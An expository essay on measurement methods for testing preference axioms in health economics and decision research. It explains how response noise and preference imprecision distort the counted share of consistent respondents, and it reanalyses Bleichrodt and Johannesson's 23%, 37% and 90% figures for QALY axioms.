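# Estimating the Share of Consistent Respondents When Answers Are Noisy

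## What does it mean for a respondent to be consistent, and why is counting not enough?

Economists, psychologists and health researchers often test whether people's preferences satisfy an axiom, which is a condition that a person's preferences must meet for a given model to represent them. They ask a sample of people questions, check each person's answers against the axiom, and report the share who pass. This share matters when a model is used to make comparisons that affect people. Health agencies, for example, use one such model to compare treatments, and if it fits few people's preferences, its results describe few people.

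People's answers do not always match their preferences, because people misread questions, hesitate, round off and change their minds. Answers can therefore break an axiom that the person's preferences satisfy, and the reverse can also happen. A *consistent respondent* is a person whose underlying preferences satisfy the axiom under test, whatever their recorded answers show. The *apparent share* is the proportion of respondents whose recorded answers pass the test, and the *true share* is the proportion who are consistent. Researchers observe the apparent share but usually want the true one. Developers who train AI systems on the judgments of raters (people who score or compare AI outputs) have the same problem.

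### The time trade-off

Suppose an interviewer asks you to compare living for 10 years with regular back pain to living for fewer years in full health, with death following in both cases. If you decide that 6 healthy years would be exactly as good as the 10 years with back pain, your *time trade-off weight* for the back pain is 6/10, or 0.6. In general, if X healthy years are as good as T years in the worse state, the weight is X/T.

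*The effect of duration and time preference* notes that 10 years is the standard timeframe. The method is still used. In 2022, interviewers for *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin disease, asked people in Britain to choose between 10 years in a described state and a shorter healthy life. They raised and lowered the number of healthy years until the person could not choose, then divided that number by 10.

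Analysts use the weights to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life in one number. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs, so a treatment that restores full health for those ten years gains 4. But not all patients are ill for ten years. Attema and Brouwer (2010) point out in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* that analysts normally attach the same weight to a health state however long it lasts.

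That practice needs an axiom, *constant proportional tradeoff*. Here (Q, T) means T years in health state Q, and ~ means "is exactly as good as". Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, state the condition for a state Q₂ that is better than Q₁ and a number α between 0 and 1.

If (Q₁, T) ~ (Q₂, αT), then (Q₁, βT) ~ (Q₂, βαT) for every β ≥ 0.

When Q₂ is full health, α is the time trade-off weight, and the axiom requires it to be the same for every duration. If 10 years with back pain are as good to you as 6 healthy years, then 30 years with back pain must be as good as 18 healthy ones, and 10 months with back pain as good as 6 healthy months.

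If the axiom fails, an analyst can undervalue a cure. Suppose you consider 12 healthy years as good as 30 years with back pain, which implies a weight of 0.4. An analyst who instead applies the 0.6 from the ten-year question will count your 30 years as 18 QALYs, and will therefore value a lifelong cure at 12 healthy years when it is worth 18 to you.

The QALY model requires more than constant proportional tradeoff. Bleichrodt and Johannesson describe a result by Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, who found that for a person who obeys the usual axioms for choice under risk, the model also requires an independence condition on gambles over length and quality of life, and neutrality toward risk in life years. Studies that test risk neutrality directly mostly reject it. A more general QALY model drops risk neutrality but still requires constant proportional tradeoff.

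### Transitivity

The other running example, *transitivity*, is simpler to state and appears in almost every theory of choice. It is the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A set of choices that violates it, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is a *cycle*. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, call the axiom a central assumption of their field. It is central because a utility function assigns each option a number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is also higher than C's.

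Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, use three gambles: a 50% chance of $100, a 58% chance of $92 and a 66% chance of $84. Offering them in pairs gives three choices with two possible answers each, so there are eight possible response patterns. Two of these are cycles and six are transitive. A respondent who flips a coin for every answer shows no preference, but she still gives a transitive pattern 75% of the time. A report that 80% of respondents avoided a cycle on one such triple is therefore weak evidence that they were consistent.

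People also give cyclic answers about quantities that cannot form real cycles. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, a study of how people rank motives, 8% of the triples checked violated transitivity, and about a third of the participants had at least one violation. The same participants also ordered age, height and weight, and 2.6% of those orderings violated transitivity. Some of the 8% is therefore presumably carelessness too, though the study does not establish how much. The share of participants with a violation is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many triples each person faced. Someone who goes wrong on 2.6% of triples, independently each time, has a 23% chance of at least one violation in ten triples.

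### Why answers fail a test

Suppose a respondent judges 10 years in some health state equal to 6 healthy years, and 30 years in it equal to 15. Her weights are 0.6 and 0.5, so she fails the test of constant proportional tradeoff. This can happen in four quite different ways.

A respondent whose answers conflict may have made a mistake. *Response noise* is random variation in answers while the underlying preference stays the same, and it includes misreading, forgetting a figure and ticking the wrong box. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer only about 75–85% of the time on average. The changed answers need not all be mistakes, since the paper also names utility that shifts with the person's circumstances as a common source of variation.

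Or she may have had no exact figure to report. *Preference imprecision* is a person's own uncertainty, over some range of values, about which option they prefer. Perhaps anything from 5 to 7 healthy years seems about right to her for the ten-year question, and anything from 15 to 21 for the thirty-year one. She has to write something, so she writes 6 and 15. A weight of 0.6 fits both ranges, so her judgment doesn't conflict with the axiom. Bleichrodt and Johannesson thought imprecision likely among their student respondents, who were new both to the health states and to the idea of giving up years of life for better health. A person can report imprecision when she first answers a question, if somebody asks, whereas noise can be detected only by repeating the question.

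A third possibility is that her preference changed between the questions. By the time she reached the thirty-year question, she had thought harder about the pain, and if the interviewer had gone back to the ten-year question, she would now have said 5. Her preferences satisfied the axiom at each moment, and the violation appears only when answers from different moments are combined. Birnbaum and Wan define true preferences as transitive if the person never holds an intransitive pattern at any one time. They also report a sign of such changes. People reverse fewer choices between sessions close together in time than between sessions far apart, a difference that slips at a steady rate would not produce.

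Finally, 0.6 and 0.5 may be exactly what she thinks, in which case she does violate the axiom. Attema and Brouwer give an example of a person who values distant years less than near ones. This person judges 10 years in a health state equal to 5 healthy years, and 20 years equal to 7.73, so her weights are 0.5 and 0.39. Once the later years are discounted as she discounts them, she gives up the same proportion of value both times. She is inconsistent only in the sense that a model with one weight for every duration does not represent her.

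An inconsistent respondent may also pass by luck, or because she answers by a rule of thumb. In *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*, Dolan and Stalmeier examined whether 91 respondents used one such rule, which is to offer the same percentage of the remaining years whatever the question. A person who follows this rule can appear to satisfy constant proportional tradeoff perfectly. But for a very bad state that she could endure only for a limited time, the rule yields answers that contradict her other preferences. Dolan and Stalmeier concluded that respondents did seem to be using it.

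### From the apparent share to the true share

How far can these errors move a count? Let π be the true share, s the probability that a consistent respondent passes the test, and q the probability that an inconsistent respondent passes it. Everyone who passes belongs to one group or the other, so the apparent share a is

a = πs + (1 − π)q.

The right-hand side equals q + π(s − q). Subtract q and divide by s − q to get the true share:

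π = (a − q) / (s − q).

Suppose 45 of 100 respondents pass, where consistent people pass at a rate of s = 0.70 and inconsistent people at q = 0.20. Then π = 0.25/0.50, or 50%. Of the 50 consistent people, 35 pass, and 10 of the 50 inconsistent people also pass, which makes 45. The raw count is only five points too low, but it misclassifies 25 people. It misses 15 consistent people who failed and includes 10 inconsistent people who passed, so the errors partly offset each other. If 80% of the population were consistent, we would expect 60% to pass; if 10% were, we would expect 25%. With these pass rates, the expected apparent share always lies between 20% and 70%. It equals the true share only at 40%, overstating lower shares and understating higher ones.

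These calculations assume that we know s and q, but normally we don't. If the apparent share is 45% and s is 0.70, the true share falls from 58% to 38% as q rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The range widens if s is uncertain too. The table gives the true share for the same apparent share.

| | q = 0.10 | q = 0.20 | q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.60 | 70% | 63% | 50% |
| s = 0.70 | 58% | 50% | 38% |
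| s = 0.80 | 50% | 42% | 30% |

If we know only that s lies between 0.60 and 0.80 and q between 0.10 and 0.30, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If we know nothing about s and q, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The observed pass rate of 45% would fit a population in which everyone is consistent, if consistent people pass 45% of the time and inconsistent people never do. It would also fit one in which no one is consistent, if inconsistent people pass 45% of the time and consistent people pass more often.

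Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction now named after them. In their setting, s is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a true case, and 1 − q is its specificity, the probability that a healthy person tests negative. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the formula to 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. With sensitivity 0.941 and specificity 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

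The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the same example, the standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study. Even when s and q are known exactly, the standard error of the true share is that of the apparent share divided by s − q. In the example with s = 0.70 and q = 0.20, the correction doubles the standard error.

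The formula fails when s and q are equal, because the test then passes both kinds of people at the same rate and its results give no information about either. Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0 or above 100% means the chosen pass rates could not have produced the observed count, so the analyst can rule those rates out.

With transitivity, for example, s and q both depend only on the *error rate* e, the probability that a recorded choice is the opposite of the person's underlying preference. A transitive person shows a cycle if she errs on one particular choice and gets the other two right, or gets that one right and errs on the other two. If errors on the three choices are independent, the probability of this is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), so s = 1 − e(1 − e). A person with a real cycle still shows one if she errs on no choice or on all three. The probability of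 this is 1 − 3e(1 − e), so q = 3e(1 − e).

At an error rate of 10%, s is 0.91 and q is 0.27. If 90% of respondents pass, the true share of consistent respondents is 98%, and nearly all the cycles in the data come from noise. At an error rate of 5%, the same pass rate gives a true share of 94%. At 15%, the formula returns more than 100%, so an error rate that high does not fit the data, sampling error aside. At 50%, every respondent answers like the coin-flipper, and s and q are both 0.75.

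### Where the pass rates come from

Edwards and colleagues could consult a validation study in which a laboratory assay had established who was infected, but there is no assay for an underlying preference. The values of s and q also depend on how strict the test is. Suppose that stated weights scatter around a person's real weight with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that inconsistent people have real weights 0.10 apart at the two durations. If the researcher passes anyone whose two stated weights lie within 0.05 of each other, s is about 0.52 and q about 0.22. If she allows a gap of 0.10, s rises to 0.84 and q to 0.50. In a population where 60% are consistent, the apparent share would be 40% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one. The apparent share also depends on how badly the inconsistent people violate the axiom, because q would be lower if their real weights were further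 apart.

Researchers have found several ways to learn about the pass rates, but these don't all provide the same information. One way is to ask respondents for the range over which they find it hard to choose, and to pass anyone whose ranges overlap. This range is called a *personal confidence interval*, though it has nothing to do with statistical sampling. Using it brings s closer to 1, because imprecision alone no longer makes a consistent person fail. It also raises q, but we can't tell from the ranges by how much. In Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment, it helped raise the apparent share of consistent respondents from 23% to as much as 90%.

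An analyst can estimate both s and q by asking the same questions more than once. If a person answers a question differently within a few minutes, the analyst can treat the reversal as an error, estimate the error rate and use it to calculate the pass rates. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 participants judge each problem four times and used a *true-and-error model*, which estimates error rates and the shares of people holding each preference pattern from the same answers.

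Choice frequencies (how often a person picks A over B across many repetitions) also provide information about the pass rates, but only under assumptions about the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) showed in *Time Will Tell* that response times can replace some of those assumptions. When the response times meet a certain condition, combining them with the choices reveals which option a person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. A researcher could then test the axiom on these recovered preferences, where s should be closer to 1 and q closer to 0.

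When answers are amounts, such as years or sums of money, analysts usually use a full measurement-error model. They specify how answers scatter around a person's real value and how real values differ between people, then calculate s and q from the model, as with the stated weights above. If the specification is wrong, s and q can be wrong too. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a test of whether preferences are stable may fail because the preferences are unstable or because the assumptions about noise and about differences between people are wrong.

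## How did one health study get 23%, 37% and 90% from the same answers?

In 1997, Bleichrodt and Johannesson reported in *Medical Decision Making* that 23%, 37% or 90% of their respondents satisfied constant proportional tradeoff, depending on how they decided whether two time trade-off weights were close enough to count as equal. All three figures are apparent shares calculated from the same answers by 172 students.

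Earlier tests had not allowed for imprecise preferences. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein had put time trade-off questions to a few people and found that only 9 of 30 answers fitted the axiom. Bleichrodt (1996) points out in *Applications of utility theory in the economic evaluation of health care* that five of those nine were refusals to give up any time. A refusal gives a weight of 1 at every duration, so it fits the axiom automatically. Bleichrodt and Johannesson designed their questionnaire to let respondents show how imprecise their preferences were.

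### The experiment

The respondents were undergraduates, 80 at the Stockholm School of Economics and 92 at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The researchers recruited them from courses in economics, statistics and health policy and paid them about $15 each. They ran 17 sessions of about an hour, with an average of ten students each, and explained each task before the group attempted it.

The test used two health states, B and D, which describe common forms of back pain and rheumatism. A person in state B can wash and dress without help and do every task at home and at work, though with some difficulty, but has to give up certain leisure activities and often has light to moderate pain. State D is worse in every respect. A person in state D cannot do some tasks at all, has some difficulty washing and dressing, misses many leisure activities and often has moderate to severe pain.

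Each student answered three time trade-off questions. In version 1 of the questionnaire, 87 students considered 10 years in state D, then 30 years in D, then 30 years in B. In version 2, 85 students considered 10 years in B, then 30 years in B, then 30 years in D. The individual test therefore compares a student's two weights for the same state, which is D in version 1 and B in version 2. Bleichrodt and Johannesson randomly assigned whole sessions to the two versions, according to their companion article on the same students, *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations* (1997).

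For each question, the students marked a line showing numbers of healthy years. The instructions suggested marking the clear cases first, with a minus sign wherever the student definitely preferred the longer life in the health state and a plus sign wherever she definitely preferred the shorter healthy life. She then put a star at every value where she found it hard to choose. The starred values, divided by the number of years in the health state, made up her personal confidence interval. The researchers chose this format because marking the clear cases first tends to leave a gap in the middle. But they didn't insist on a range, and many students starred a single value.

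### Three ways to count

The strictest count includes only students whose two weights were equal, which was 39 of the 172, or 22.7%. Three of those 39 had refused to give up any years in either question. Without them, the share is 36 of 169, or 21%.

For the other two counts, Bleichrodt and Johannesson used an overlap rule. A student passes if her intervals for the 10-year and 30-year questions share at least one weight. They compared this rule to a significance test, in that overlapping intervals mean the difference between the two weights is not significant given the uncertainty she reported.

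The rule needs an interval for each answer, but students stated intervals for only 92 responses. One solution is to treat answers given as a single value as exact. The article reports that 37.0% of students pass this way, which can't be correct to the decimal, because 63 of 172 is 36.6% and 64 is 37.2%. According to the counts in an appendix to Bleichrodt's thesis, 64 students pass. The main text of the thesis has 37.5% for version 1 and 36.5% for version 2, so the published figure may be the average of the two.

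The other solution is to supply the missing intervals. The researchers used the median imprecision among the intervals that students had stated to give each single-value answer an artificial interval of plus or minus 0.075 around its weight. A student who stated no intervals now passed if her two weights were no more than 0.15 apart. With this change, 155 students (90.1%) passed. Using the mean imprecision instead would have widened the artificial interval to plus or minus 0.09, and two more students would have passed.

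The table sorts the students into five categories, first with stated intervals only and then with the artificial ones added.

| Student's two weights | Stated intervals only | Artificial intervals added |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year weight higher, no overlap | 54 | 10 |
| 10-year weight higher, overlap | 14 | 58 |
| Equal | 39 | 39 |
| 10-year weight lower, overlap | 11 | 58 |
| 10-year weight lower, no overlap | 54 | 7 |
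| Students who pass | 64 | 155 |

In the final count, 116 students passed without equal weights. Only 25 of them did so on intervals they had stated themselves, while the other 91 needed an artificial interval supplied by the researchers. Those 91, more than half the sample, must each have given at least one answer without an interval. Most of the rise from 23% to 90% therefore comes from the artificial intervals.

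With equal weights required, 16% of the Swedish students and 28% of the Dutch students passed. With stated intervals, 31% and 42% passed. Once the researchers added the artificial intervals, 91% of the Swedish students and 89% of the Dutch students passed, slightly reversing the gap.

### One respondent in all three counts

Suppose a student with version 1 of the questionnaire finds it hard to choose between 10 years in state D and anything from 5.5 to 6.5 healthy years. Her interval of weights runs from 0.55 to 0.65. Using the midpoint, as Bleichrodt did in another experiment in the thesis, gives her a single weight of 0.60. For 30 years in state D, she stars only one value, 15 healthy years, which gives a weight of 0.50.

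She fails the strict count because 0.50 is not 0.60. She also fails the count that uses only stated intervals, because her 30-year answer counts as exactly 0.50 and her 10-year interval starts at 0.55. The artificial interval widens the 30-year answer to 0.425–0.575, which overlaps with 0.55–0.65, so she passes the final count.

The next table shows what would have happened if she had given the same 10-year answer and a different 30-year one.

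| 30-year answer (healthy years) | Weight | Equal weights | Stated intervals only | Artificial intervals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.60 | pass | pass | pass |
| Anywhere from 14 to 17 | 0.47–0.57 | fail | pass | pass |
| 15 | 0.50 | fail | fail | pass |
| 12 | 0.40 | fail | fail | fail |

A student who stars 14 to 17 and a student who stars 15 may have almost the same view of state D. The middle count separates them because only the first marked a range.

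### Why the authors spoke of minimum and maximum estimates

Bleichrodt and Johannesson called 90.1% a maximum estimate because they thought the artificial intervals were, if anything, too wide. The students had been told, both in writing and aloud, that they could mark a range. A student who marked a single value anyway may have had a fairly precise preference, and an interval of plus or minus 0.075 could then hide a real difference between her weights.

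In the thesis, Bleichrodt also argues that the order of the questions made any difference between a student's answers more likely to be real. The 30-year question came straight after the 10-year one, so students could easily see how similar the two were. A student who was unsure but thought the two cases alike would probably settle her uncertainty the same way both times and give matching answers.

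The researchers considered 37.0% a minimum estimate because it treats every single value as exact, and they found it hard to believe that inexperienced students could be so certain. A range also takes more work than a single value, since a student has to consider where it begins and ends, and some students may have marked single values to save effort. The researchers warned that the adjusted shares needed very careful interpretation and suggested that future studies require everyone to state an interval. Both labels depend on why students marked single values, and neither accounts for response noise.

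### The same test with gambles

The students also answered questions about a second axiom of the QALY model. *Utility independence* (here, of quality of life from length of life) requires that a person's preferences among gambles over health states do not depend on length of life, as long as every outcome has the same length. Researchers can test it with the *standard gamble*. A respondent compares T years in a health state for certain with a treatment that either gives her T years in full health or kills her immediately. The researcher looks for the probability of success, p, at which the respondent finds the two options equally good. This probability is the standard gamble weight of the health state.

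If you would accept up to a 20% risk of death to avoid 10 years of back pain, your weight for the back pain is 0.80. Utility independence requires you to accept the same 20% risk to avoid 30 years of it.

To see why, write the utility of T years in health state Q as W(Q) × V(T), where W depends only on the health state and V only on the duration. Utility independence leads to this form once we also assume that all health states are equally good when they last for no time at all. Set W to 1 for full health and the utility of immediate death to 0. If the respondent is indifferent, then

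W(Q) × V(T) = p × V(T) + (1 − p) × 0.

Dividing by V(T) gives p = W(Q), so the duration drops out.

The students marked a line of probabilities with the same three signs, and the researchers again counted in three ways. Here the median imprecision gave an artificial interval of plus or minus 0.05.

| Axiom | Equal weights | Stated intervals only | Artificial intervals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional tradeoff | 22.7% | 37.0% | 90.1% |
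| Utility independence | 13.4% | 18.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10.5% | 68.6% |

In a scanned copy of the article online, the abstract has 88.8% where the table has 68.6%. The abstract also gives the number of students as 118, and 118 of 172 is 68.6%, which matches the body of the article.

Utility independence does worse by every measure, although the last column exaggerates the difference because two gamble weights without stated intervals had to lie within 0.10 of each other to pass, while two time trade-off weights could be 0.15 apart. The direction of the differences is better evidence. In the gambles, 108 students had a higher weight for 10 years than for 30, and only 41 had a lower one. In the time trade-off, 68 had a higher weight for 10 years and 65 had a lower one. If imprecision alone made the weights unequal, we would expect a roughly even split, so at least some students' gamble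 weights seem to have really fallen with duration.

Bala, Wood and colleagues, in *Are Health States “Timeless”?*, also found that most respondents' standard gamble weights for a state of severe pain depended on how long it lasted. They interviewed 114 elderly people about periods of 1 year and 20 years. According to Tsuchiya and Dolan's 2005 systematic review, *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, about 25% of the respondents satisfied utility independence, and the others departed from it in no consistent direction.

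The last row of the table matters because a person who satisfies both axioms fits the more general QALY model. In this model V(T) is Tʳ, where r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Suppose her time trade-off weight for a health state is w, so that T years in the state are as good to her as wT healthy years. Then W(Q) × Tʳ = (wT)ʳ, so her standard gamble weight W(Q) must be wʳ. If w = 0.6 and r = 0.7, for example, her standard gamble weight is about 0.70. She can give different weights in the two tasks and still fit the model, as long as neither weight changes with duration.

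Only ten students had equal weights in both tasks and so passed the strict tests of both utility independence and constant proportional tradeoff. They made up 43.5% of the 23 students who passed the utility independence test, whereas only 19.5% of the other students passed the constant proportional tradeoff test. Some students may have more orderly preferences than others. But a student who disliked the tasks could also pass both tests by repeating her earlier percentage, which Bleichrodt and Johannesson suggested people might do to save effort. The link between the two axioms disappears when the artificial intervals are applied, because most students then pass both tests.

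### What the averages show

Bleichrodt and Johannesson also compared mean weights. The comparisons in this table are within groups, so the same students gave both answers.

| Health state | Time trade-off, 10 years | Time trade-off, 30 years | Standard gamble, 10 years | Standard gamble, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (version 1) | 0.590 | 0.589 | 0.702 | 0.678 |
| B (version 2) | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.897 | 0.851 |

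Neither time trade-off difference was statistically significant, so the researchers could not reject constant proportional tradeoff. They did reject utility independence, because the standard gamble weight was significantly lower for 30 years in both health states. The sample gave this comparison a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

The time trade-off means are nearly equal even though 77% of the students gave unequal weights. If half of a group go from 0.65 to 0.55 and the other half from 0.55 to 0.65, the mean stays at 0.60 and nobody has given the same weight twice. An equal mean is good evidence that departures cancel out, but very little evidence of how many people satisfy the axiom. Some analysts need only the mean. Tsuchiya and Dolan found in their review that the assumptions of the QALY model hold much better for averages than for individuals, and considered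 this encouraging for economic evaluations, which use average values. These results don't establish whether departures also cancel out in other studies.

Because some students might have simply repeated a percentage, the researchers also compared means between groups. They compared the weight for 10 years in state D from version 1 with the weight for 30 years in D from version 2, where nobody had seen the 10-year question for D. They did the same for state B. These comparisons rejected neither axiom. For utility independence, this may be because comparing different people is a weaker test, with only a 45% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

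The article reports no sign that students had anchored on their earlier answers, but in the thesis Bleichrodt found it hard to draw a definite conclusion about this for the time trade-off. Anchoring may not show in the mean. If some students' weights would have risen with duration and others' would have fallen, repeating the earlier percentage would remove both changes and could leave the mean unchanged. Anchoring could still inflate all three counts of individual students, because each compares two answers that the same student gave in succession. Any student who repeated a percentage out of convenience is among the 39 with equal weights, and therefore also among the 64 and the 155.

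In his thesis, Bleichrodt suggested that both axioms hold approximately and that health researchers might switch to the more general QALY model. In their article a year later, he and Johannesson kept the claim for constant proportional tradeoff but described the evidence for utility independence as much weaker. The standard gamble may be part of the problem, because its weights are valid only if people follow expected utility theory, and many don't. When Bleichrodt and Pinto later ran tests that remain valid when people violate that theory, in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, their data did support treating quality and length of life as separable.

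## Do 37% and 90% bound the true share?

Bleichrodt and Johannesson called 37% a minimum and 90% a maximum, but adjusting for imprecision corrects only one of the two mistakes that a count can make. Widening the interval can turn a fail into a pass, but never a pass into a fail. The adjustment therefore adds consistent students whose answers looked inconsistent, but it doesn't remove the inconsistent students who had already passed, and it may add other inconsistent students.

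### When each figure would be a bound

A count of the students who pass is too low if more consistent students fail than inconsistent students pass, and too high if fewer do. With stated intervals only, 64 students (37%) passed and 108 failed. The true share is at least 37% if the 108 include at least as many consistent students as the 64 include inconsistent ones. That is plausible, since even a consistent student will often miss an exact match. But it isn't certain, because some of the 64 may simply have repeated a percentage. If 30 of the 64 were inconsistent and only 20 of the 108 were consistent, there would be 54 consistent students, or 31%.

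With the artificial intervals, 155 students passed and 17 failed. For 90% to be an upper bound, the 155 must include at least as many inconsistent students as the 17 include consistent ones. This is a much easier condition to meet, but response noise could still violate it. Suppose all 172 students were consistent, and their stated weights scattered around their real ones with a standard deviation of 0.064, or about eight months on the ten-year question and two years on the thirty-year one. Around 10% of the students would then give weights more than 0.15 apart and fail, so the measured share would be 90% even though the true share was 100%.

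If the researchers were right that students who marked a single value had fairly precise preferences, so that each of these students had a real range inside the artificial one, then between 64 and 155 students had overlapping ranges. These are valid bounds on the number who would have passed if everyone had stated an accurate range. To bound the true share, we also need to know how many people with overlapping ranges satisfy the axiom, and how many people who satisfy it have ranges that don't overlap.

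### What an overlap means

Overlap is a weak requirement, because two ranges overlap if even one weight fits both. Take again the student who was unsure about anything from 5.5 to 6.5 healthy years for 10 years in state D. If we apply constant proportional tradeoff to the whole range, she should find it hard to choose between 30 years in state D and anything from 16.5 to 19.5 healthy years. Suppose she stars 12 to 17 instead. Her ranges of weights are 0.55–0.65 and 0.40–0.57, which overlap, so she passes. But she is sure that 18 healthy years are better than 30 years in state D, although she can't decide whether 6 healthy years are better than 10 years in state D, which is the same proportion.

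*On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* gives a formal account of preferences like hers. Under its axioms, a person strictly prefers one good to another exactly when the most she would pay for the first exceeds the least she would accept for the second. Each good then has an interval of utility instead of a single number, and she has no strict preference between goods whose intervals overlap. Theorists call this ranking an *interval order*.

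A respondent can have no strict preference between two things without judging them equal. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same isn't true of overlapping ranges. Suppose a respondent's ranges of weights are 0.56–0.66 for 10 years, 0.48–0.58 for 20 years and 0.40–0.50 for 30 years. She passes a test that compares 10 years with 20 and one that compares 20 with 30, because those ranges overlap. She fails a test that compares 10 years with 30, because those ranges don't. Her weights fall steadily with duration, but whether a researcher notices depends on which two durations the questionnaire includes.

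### How hard is the test to pass?

The artificial intervals allow a gap of up to 0.15, so someone with real weights of 0.60 and 0.50 passes every time she answers exactly. Yet at 30 years, the difference is worth three healthy years to her.

Many students would pass the adjusted test even if their thirty-year answer had nothing to do with their other answer. The standard errors in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's article imply that the weights in the individual tests had standard deviations of about 0.17 to 0.19. If both of a student's weights were drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.18, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2, or about 0.255. It would fall within 0.15 of zero, and so pass the test, 44% of the time.

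The next table extends the illustration to other interval widths. For the consistent person and the person with a real difference of 0.10, stated weights scatter around their real weights with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Artificial interval | Largest gap that passes | Consistent person passes | Person with a real difference of 0.10 passes | Unrelated weights pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.025 | 0.05 | 52% | 22% | 16% |
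| ±0.05 | 0.10 | 84% | 50% | 31% |
| ±0.075 | 0.15 | 97% | 76% | 44% |
| ±0.09 | 0.18 | 99% | 87% | 52% |

At ±0.075, the test passes nearly all consistent people, but also three-quarters of those with a real difference of 0.10. If the sample contained only these two groups, all with artificial intervals, the correction formula would turn the 90% into an estimated true share of about 69%. This estimate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points even if both pass rates were known exactly, because the rates are so close together. An interval of ±0.05 separates the two groups better.

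The ±0.05 row also applies to the standard gamble, where unrelated weights with the same spread would pass only 31% of the time.

Treating an inconsistent person's two answers as unrelated is optimistic, because it understates her chance of passing. Someone who dreads back pain will give it a low weight at both durations, even if the two weights differ, so her answers will be closer together than those of two strangers. The illustration changes as follows when the two weights are correlated, assuming that every consistent person passes.

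| Correlation between an inconsistent person's weights | Inconsistent people who pass | True share if 90% pass overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 47% |

At a correlation of about 0.87, 90% of people would pass even though no one's real weights were equal. Most of the differences would be small, so I doubt anyone would say that such a population violates the axiom badly. But the 90% would then be the share of people who come within 0.15 of satisfying the axiom, not the share who satisfy it, and whether 0.15 is small depends on what the weights are used for.

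### Do stated ranges measure noise?

A person's range reports how imprecise her preferences are, and it takes evidence to show that this imprecision is correlated with noise in her answers. If the range did show how much her answers vary, the overlap rule would be better justified, because she could fail only when her weights differed by more than noise could explain.

The method comes from research on road safety. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994), in *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, asked people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of a non-fatal road injury and how much they would accept to bear a higher risk. People in such surveys usually ask for much more than they would pay, and the researchers wondered whether imprecision was the reason. Someone unsure about any amount between £50 and £200 might cautiously offer £50 as a buyer and demand £200 as a seller,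 without contradicting herself. To find such ranges, the researchers turned discs that displayed one amount after another, and respondents said which amounts they were sure about and which they were not.

People's preferences were significantly imprecise, but this explained only part of the gap between what they would accept for an increase in risk and what they would pay for an equal reduction. Respondents gave their own ranges, and the least they would accept was often still more than the most they would pay. So allowing for imprecision doesn't necessarily eliminate a discrepancy.

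Whatever remains after such an allowance could be noise or a real feature of people's preferences. *Loss aversion*, a tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, would make sellers ask for more even if everybody knew exactly what they wanted. *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?* (Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk, 2026) proposes axioms that characterise the contributions of loss aversion and imprecision separately. The overlap rule does not separate the two. If a student's weights really differ and she is also unsure about both of them, the rule attributes the whole difference to imprecision.

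Ranges can also be wrong in ways that respondents don't notice. *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation* (Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1997), which reports another survey on road safety, found considerable imprecision and systematic biases, and the amounts people stated barely changed with the amount of safety on offer. If the form of a question shifts someone's whole range up or down, the shift can't be detected from the range's width.

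#### Ranges and repeated valuations

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, made the most direct comparison between ranges and noise. They gave participants at the University of Nottingham tables comparing a lottery with a rising series of certain amounts. One lottery offered a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, and its table ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. In each row, participants said whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also had to mark the point where they would switch from the lottery to the money, which gave a single value for the lottery. At the end, the experimenters paid people according to their choice in a randomly picked row. This gave participants a financial reason to choose the switching point carefully, but not to report accurately the range where they were unsure.

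The analysis covers 79 people and 33 lotteries, divided between two types of session. People saw 14 of the lotteries again at the end, after other tasks and a break of about 15 minutes spent on something else. On average, 87% of people reported a range for a given lottery. The ranges were about as wide the second time as the first, and the average width changed significantly for only one of the 14 lotteries.

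Lotteries with wide ranges also had unstable valuations. Across the 14 repeated lotteries, average range width accounted for 82% of the variation in how widely people's changes in valuation were spread. This supports using ranges to compare noise between lotteries. But the overlap rule uses each person's range to decide whether that person's answers conflict, so justifying it requires evidence that people with wider ranges also have less stable valuations.

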